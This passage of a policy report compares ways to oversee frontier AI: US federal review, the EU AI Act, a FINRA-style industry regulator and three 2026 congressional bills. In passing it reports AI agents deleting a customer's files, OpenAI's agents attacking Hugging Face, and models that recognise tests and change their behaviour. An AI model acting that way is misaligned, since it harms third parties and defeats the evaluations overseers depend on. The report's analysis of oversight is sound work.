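On this view, oversight is democratic if it has four features. An elected legislature gives the regulator its authority by law and limits that authority. The regulator publishes the reasons for its decisions. Companies and members of the public can challenge those decisions before a court or another independent body. Officials can lose their jobs, either directly or because voters replace the politicians who appointed them.

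Federal oversight of AI in 2026 lacked some of these features. Executive Order 14409 provided for voluntary government review of frontier models before release. In August, senators told the administration that a rigorous and predictable review process "requires a statutory framework" (Office of Sen. Gillibrand, 2026). The Commerce Department had also imposed export controls on frontier AI, and members of both parties wrote to ask what standards and evidence it had used (Office of Rep. Liccardo). If a test is unpublished, developers can't prepare for it and the public can't judge whether passing it means much.

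### When the government is the problem

Landemore and Tasioulas would rather leave the decision to citizens' assemblies than to an ordinary agency, complaining of "the sluggish bureaucracy of state regulation." In these assemblies, members of the public, usually chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate. An assembly could advise on how much risk to accept, but it would be poorly suited to inspecting a developer's computers or deciding over a weekend whether to halt a release, so some permanent body would still have to apply its conclusions.

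An elected government may also listen too closely to the companies it regulates. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than a bill already before Congress and thought it might even have made it legally harder than before to prevent the release of a dangerous model. If a company known for urging caution writes a bill like that, legislators have reason to be wary of every developer's drafts, although they also need developers' technical advice.

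Partisanship is another danger. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the federal centre for evaluating AI models had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent. A president who could influence its evaluators might have them test a friendly company more leniently than a critical one. This is plausible, since Basu describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a bogeyman of Trump's political movement.

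The more power a regulator has, the more damage it can do by abusing that power. An agency that can block any model can block one for political reasons. Published test results and quick access to a court would make that harder. Fixed terms for senior evaluators would also help, though they would make it harder for voters to replace them. Many countries accept a similar compromise for their central banks.

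A developer is not a neutral alternative to a regulator. The public has even less power to remove a developer's chief executive than to remove an official, and the chief executive usually gains financially from a release. The evidence of capture and partisanship is a reason to limit a regulator's discretion and make its decisions public. It is also a reason to keep courts, state officials and private evaluators involved, so that the public is still protected if one agency is compromised.

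### A former chief justice's case for outside rules

Leo Strine (2025) argued in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* that companies developing AI need strictly enforced external rules. He might have been expected to put great faith in directors' duties, because he spent years deciding what directors owe their companies as head of Delaware's Court of Chancery and then as the state's chief justice.

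Strine begins with products such as tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded petrol, which harmed the public while companies profited from selling them. He dismisses as nonsense the assumption, often made by scholars of corporate law, that stockholders profit only after a company has satisfied everyone else with a legitimate claim on it. A company may pay dividends for years before anyone discovers the harm. By then its stockholders may have recovered more than their whole investment, and nobody makes them give the money back. Directors who answer to those stockholders are therefore under pressure to take risks that will harm other people later.

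Strine compares competition between companies to a badly refereed football match. If the referee ignores fouls, even the cleanest players are committing them by the second half to survive. He argues that a well-meaning board cannot stay well-meaning for long if its rivals gain by cheating. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause fits the comparison fairly well.

Strine would at first hold companies strictly liable when their AI harms people, even if they did not understand how the system worked. Later, a company might escape liability if it had reliable evidence that its system was safe. If a subsidiary could not pay, liability would pass to its parent company, then to that company's owners, and individual investors would have to pay if no company could. This would stop a developer from avoiding liability by using a subsidiary with no assets, but even a rich parent company and its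 investors could not pay for the worst disasters.

Strine still sees a use for corporate governance. He wants boards to have a committee that understands the company's main business and monitors the harm it could do. He also wants employees to be able to raise concerns, and directors to see for themselves how the company's AI works and how it makes money. These measures would help a company obey outside rules, but he does not offer them as a substitute for those rules.

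His article supports legal accountability in general more clearly than it supports an agency that approves models. Much of the article concerns liability, and he says he lacks the technical knowledge to advise on which uses of AI the law should permit. He also worries that companies will weaken the rules by spending on politics, which the US Supreme Court made much easier in its 2010 *Citizens United* decision. If he is right, a statute can be as weak as a company's promise, and for the same reason. He proposes restricting this spending, for example by requiring a supermajority of stockholders to approve a company's political spending plan.

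In a September 2026 letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a broad coalition, ranging from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, urged the Senate's leaders to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards. The signatories also wanted mandatory, independent audits, because voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow.

### The case for self-policing

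The Trump administration takes a different view. When the six companies signed the White House accord, Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and promised the same day not to "stifle" AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) had reported in June that the White House was sceptical of imposing any strict requirements on companies. The administration wants the United States to dominate AI, and strict rules could slow the companies it relies on to achieve this.

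The companies add that safety is good business. At the signing, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that trust and innovation were not in conflict and that "Safety is how trust is earned." This argument is persuasive for failures that customers notice, since a business whose AI agent deletes its files will probably look for another supplier. It is less persuasive when the harm falls on someone else, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

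Regulators' lack of knowledge is a more serious problem. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that adequate safety tests do not exist yet. Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they "can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, raised a similar objection to OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. It found that the proposal's most important requirements, including tests for severe risks and outside audits, relied on methods that nobody had developed.

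Even good tests may mislead. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* cites research in which models recognised with up to 80% accuracy that they were being tested, and notes that models can adjust their behaviour when they recognise a test. Showing that a model has a dangerous ability is also easier than showing that it lacks one. A nuclear inspector can count centrifuges without being better at physics than the people who built them, but evaluators may struggle to measure an AI system that is more capable than they are.

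A regulator that insisted on a meaningless test would waste money and falsely reassure people. But the companies lack meaningful tests too. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, someone still has to decide whether to release it, and not knowing is no reason to leave that decision to the company that profits. Rather than leave it to the companies, the Washington Examiner article proposes that the government license private organisations to verify models, partly because this would draw money and talent into testing.

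Governments can also acquire expertise. The UK institute has published findings on what frontier models can do and released its testing software for others to use. It lacks legal power, which Parliament could grant.

Legislatures are slow, though. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. That same week, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described consensus as "elusive" and Trump as still opposed to regulation. But Congress could fix the regulator's powers by statute and let the regulator revise the tests, so that it would not have to vote on every new one.

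### Six questions for the EU AI Act

The European Union already regulates frontier models in this way. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose AI models took effect in August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on their models, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of their training data.

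Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must test such a model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce its systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

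A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The underlying duties apply whether or not a company signs, so Meta has to show in some other way that it complies.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. The table applies this report's six questions to the rules for models with systemic risk.

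| Question | Answer under the AI Act |
| --- | --- |
| What must the company do? | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model, but the Act sets no numerical limit on risk |
| Who can enforce it? | The Commission, with review by the EU's courts |
| Who would find out about a breach? | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models itself; a panel of scientists can also alert it to dangers |
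| What does a breach cost? | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and possibly the loss of the European market |
| Who can change the rules? | The EU's legislature, though each company still writes its own safety framework |
| Do they bind competitors? | Yes, if they offer their models in the EU, wherever they are based |

The Act does better than SB 53 at detecting and penalizing violations, since California has no office charged with inspecting developers and SB 53 does not let the state order a model off the market. The threat of losing the European market may matter more than the fines, which alone would have been too small to deter the early release in the invented example.

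The Act is weaker on what the duty requires. Companies that sign the code propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, much as they do in California. The difference is that the AI Office can question those criteria and demand stronger precautions. How much risk Europeans accept will therefore depend on how confidently the office challenges companies that know their models better than it does.

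Nobody knows yet how the office will use its powers. Four months after those powers began, it does not seem to have publicly fined a company or ordered one to withdraw a model. It can ask companies for documents without announcing it, so it may have done more than is public. A first fine could take years. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first formal case, against the social network X, in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

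The Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the European market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that developers use only internally. The attack on Hugging Face came from that kind of internal work. No court has decided how much a developer must do to "mitigate" a systemic risk, or how serious the evidence must be before the Commission can restrict a model. The Act's duties are untested, like SB 53's, but a specialised office has the task of testing them.

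European orders also apply only in Europe, so a developer could withdraw a model from the EU and keep selling it in the United States. Strine points out that dangerous AI will be dangerous everywhere, whichever company releases it and wherever that company is registered. A European order could make a release less profitable, but it could not protect Europeans from an attacker who used the same model in another country.

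*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* rates the Act as "strained" on legitimacy, accountability and non-domination. It praises the Act's democratic origins but criticises the EU for leaving technical standards to private bodies and for giving industry better access than civil society to the drafting of the code. It also notes that by early 2025 only three of the 27 member states had named both of the required national authorities. That failure matters less for frontier models, which the AI Office supervises centrally. The EU has since postponed other important duties under the Act.

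### Supervised self-regulation: FINRA

A regulator could also let companies write many of the rules but keep the final say itself. American finance has used this system, called supervised self-regulation, since the 1930s. The main example today is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that polices stockbrokers.

In April 2026, Mark Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposed copying FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, for AI. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) explains how FINRA works. More than 3,000 brokerage firms belong to it, and a firm cannot sell securities to the public without joining. Members' fees pay for its budget of about $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of the SEC, which supervises it. Most of FINRA's directors must be independent of the industry.

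FINRA writes the rules, but the SEC can reject them. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months. FINRA also inspects its members and can fine them, suspend them or ban them from the industry. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

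FINRA has an uneven record. In 1994, researchers found that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were avoiding certain price fractions, which kept trading expensive for investors. The SEC responded by demanding more public representatives on the board of FINRA's predecessor, which was supposed to police that market. FINRA and the SEC later examined Bernie Madoff's firm without uncovering his enormous fraud. FINRA created an office for whistleblowers after the fraud came to light.

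Ordinary misconduct persists as well. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct. Earlier offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found new ones in the industry within a year. The researchers could discover this because FINRA publishes advisers' disciplinary records, whereas INPO does not publish what it knows about poor performers.

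Under Thomas's plan, Congress would create a supervising agency and require every frontier developer to join the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' existing association. Each member would have a seat on the forum's board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approved. If a model scored above a set level on a test of biological danger, its developer would have to complete further tests before releasing it. The forum could suspend a model whose developer skipped these tests, and Thomas suggests the agency could go to court if the forum failed to act.

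Thomas argues that this would let rules keep pace with the technology, since a framework written for OpenAI's GPT-3 would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4. Engineers from the companies would help write the tests, and the forum could pay its staff more than the government can. Because membership would be compulsory, a careful developer would no longer lose business to one that refused to join. Congress would also protect members from competition law, which can otherwise prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back products.

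Thomas partly acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with finance. FINRA has thousands of members, so no firm dominates it, whereas an AI body might have a dozen, each with great political influence. To address this, he proposes independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He also thinks a small membership would be easier to watch.

Compulsory membership stops one developer from undercutting the others, but the members might all prefer lenient rules and agree on a low standard. Like INPO, an AI body would need a strong regulator behind it. That regulator would need enough expertise to recognise a weak rule, so the plan reduces the government's need for technical knowledge but doesn't remove it.

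The supervisor would also have to confirm the most serious penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage before the SEC reviewed the decision. If courts applied the same reasoning to AI, the industry body might need the supervisor's agreement before it could shut a developer down.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three serious plans for regulating frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The plans differ most in how the government could block a model and who would examine it.

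| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Who can block a model, and how? | The government; the July version used emergency orders from the Commerce Secretary | The government, by withholding the approval that a model needs before release | The Commerce Secretary, by refusing a release or issuing an emergency order |
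| Who does the checking? | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |

Under the MONITOR Act, a model stays off the market until the government approves it. With emergency orders, the company can proceed unless an official steps in. The choice matters most when the evidence is unclear. An approval system may delay a safe and useful model, while emergency orders may let a dangerous one through because nobody could prove the danger in time.

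The FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its original version, which Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in July, relied heavily on disclosure. A summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) describes a registry of large developers and a yearly independent audit with a redacted public report. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on that version, developers would have had 72 hours to report a serious incident, and three of the four kinds of incident would have counted even if they caused no harm. Such a rule would have been more likely than SB 53 to cover the Hugging Face attack.

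*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* explains that the July version would also have let the Commerce Secretary suspend models that companies used only internally, and would have stopped states from passing new laws on some of the same subjects. Trahan's revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined, leaves stronger state laws in place.

In September, Schiff (2026) argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that Congress failed when it let social media companies regulate themselves. He called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas. He introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service's copy of his announcement.

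Private verifiers could bring expertise that the government lacks, but a licence alone would not protect them from the pressures that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. The July version of the FRONTIER Act addressed part of the problem by having Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, report each year on whether the auditors remained independent.

Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would do most of the work. When the bill's sponsors published an outline in November, Rep. Sara Jacobs said that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally and again before release, and the models would have to meet government standards. The earlier tests matter because approval before release would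 not by itself have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But even evaluators inside the company might have been too late if they examined a model only after its developer had finished testing it.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people, so a public regulator and private lawsuits would work together, as Shavell recommended. The bill's strongest provisions address the race between developers. They would let the government limit how fast the abilities of frontier models grow and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow the government to ban fully automated AI research. No charter or private lawsuit could impose such a limit on the whole industry.

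None of the bills is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but overriding a Trump veto would require two-thirds of both chambers. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power would begin almost immediately, so for the first year and a half the government could halt a dangerous model but might have neither the standards nor the resident evaluators to recognise one.
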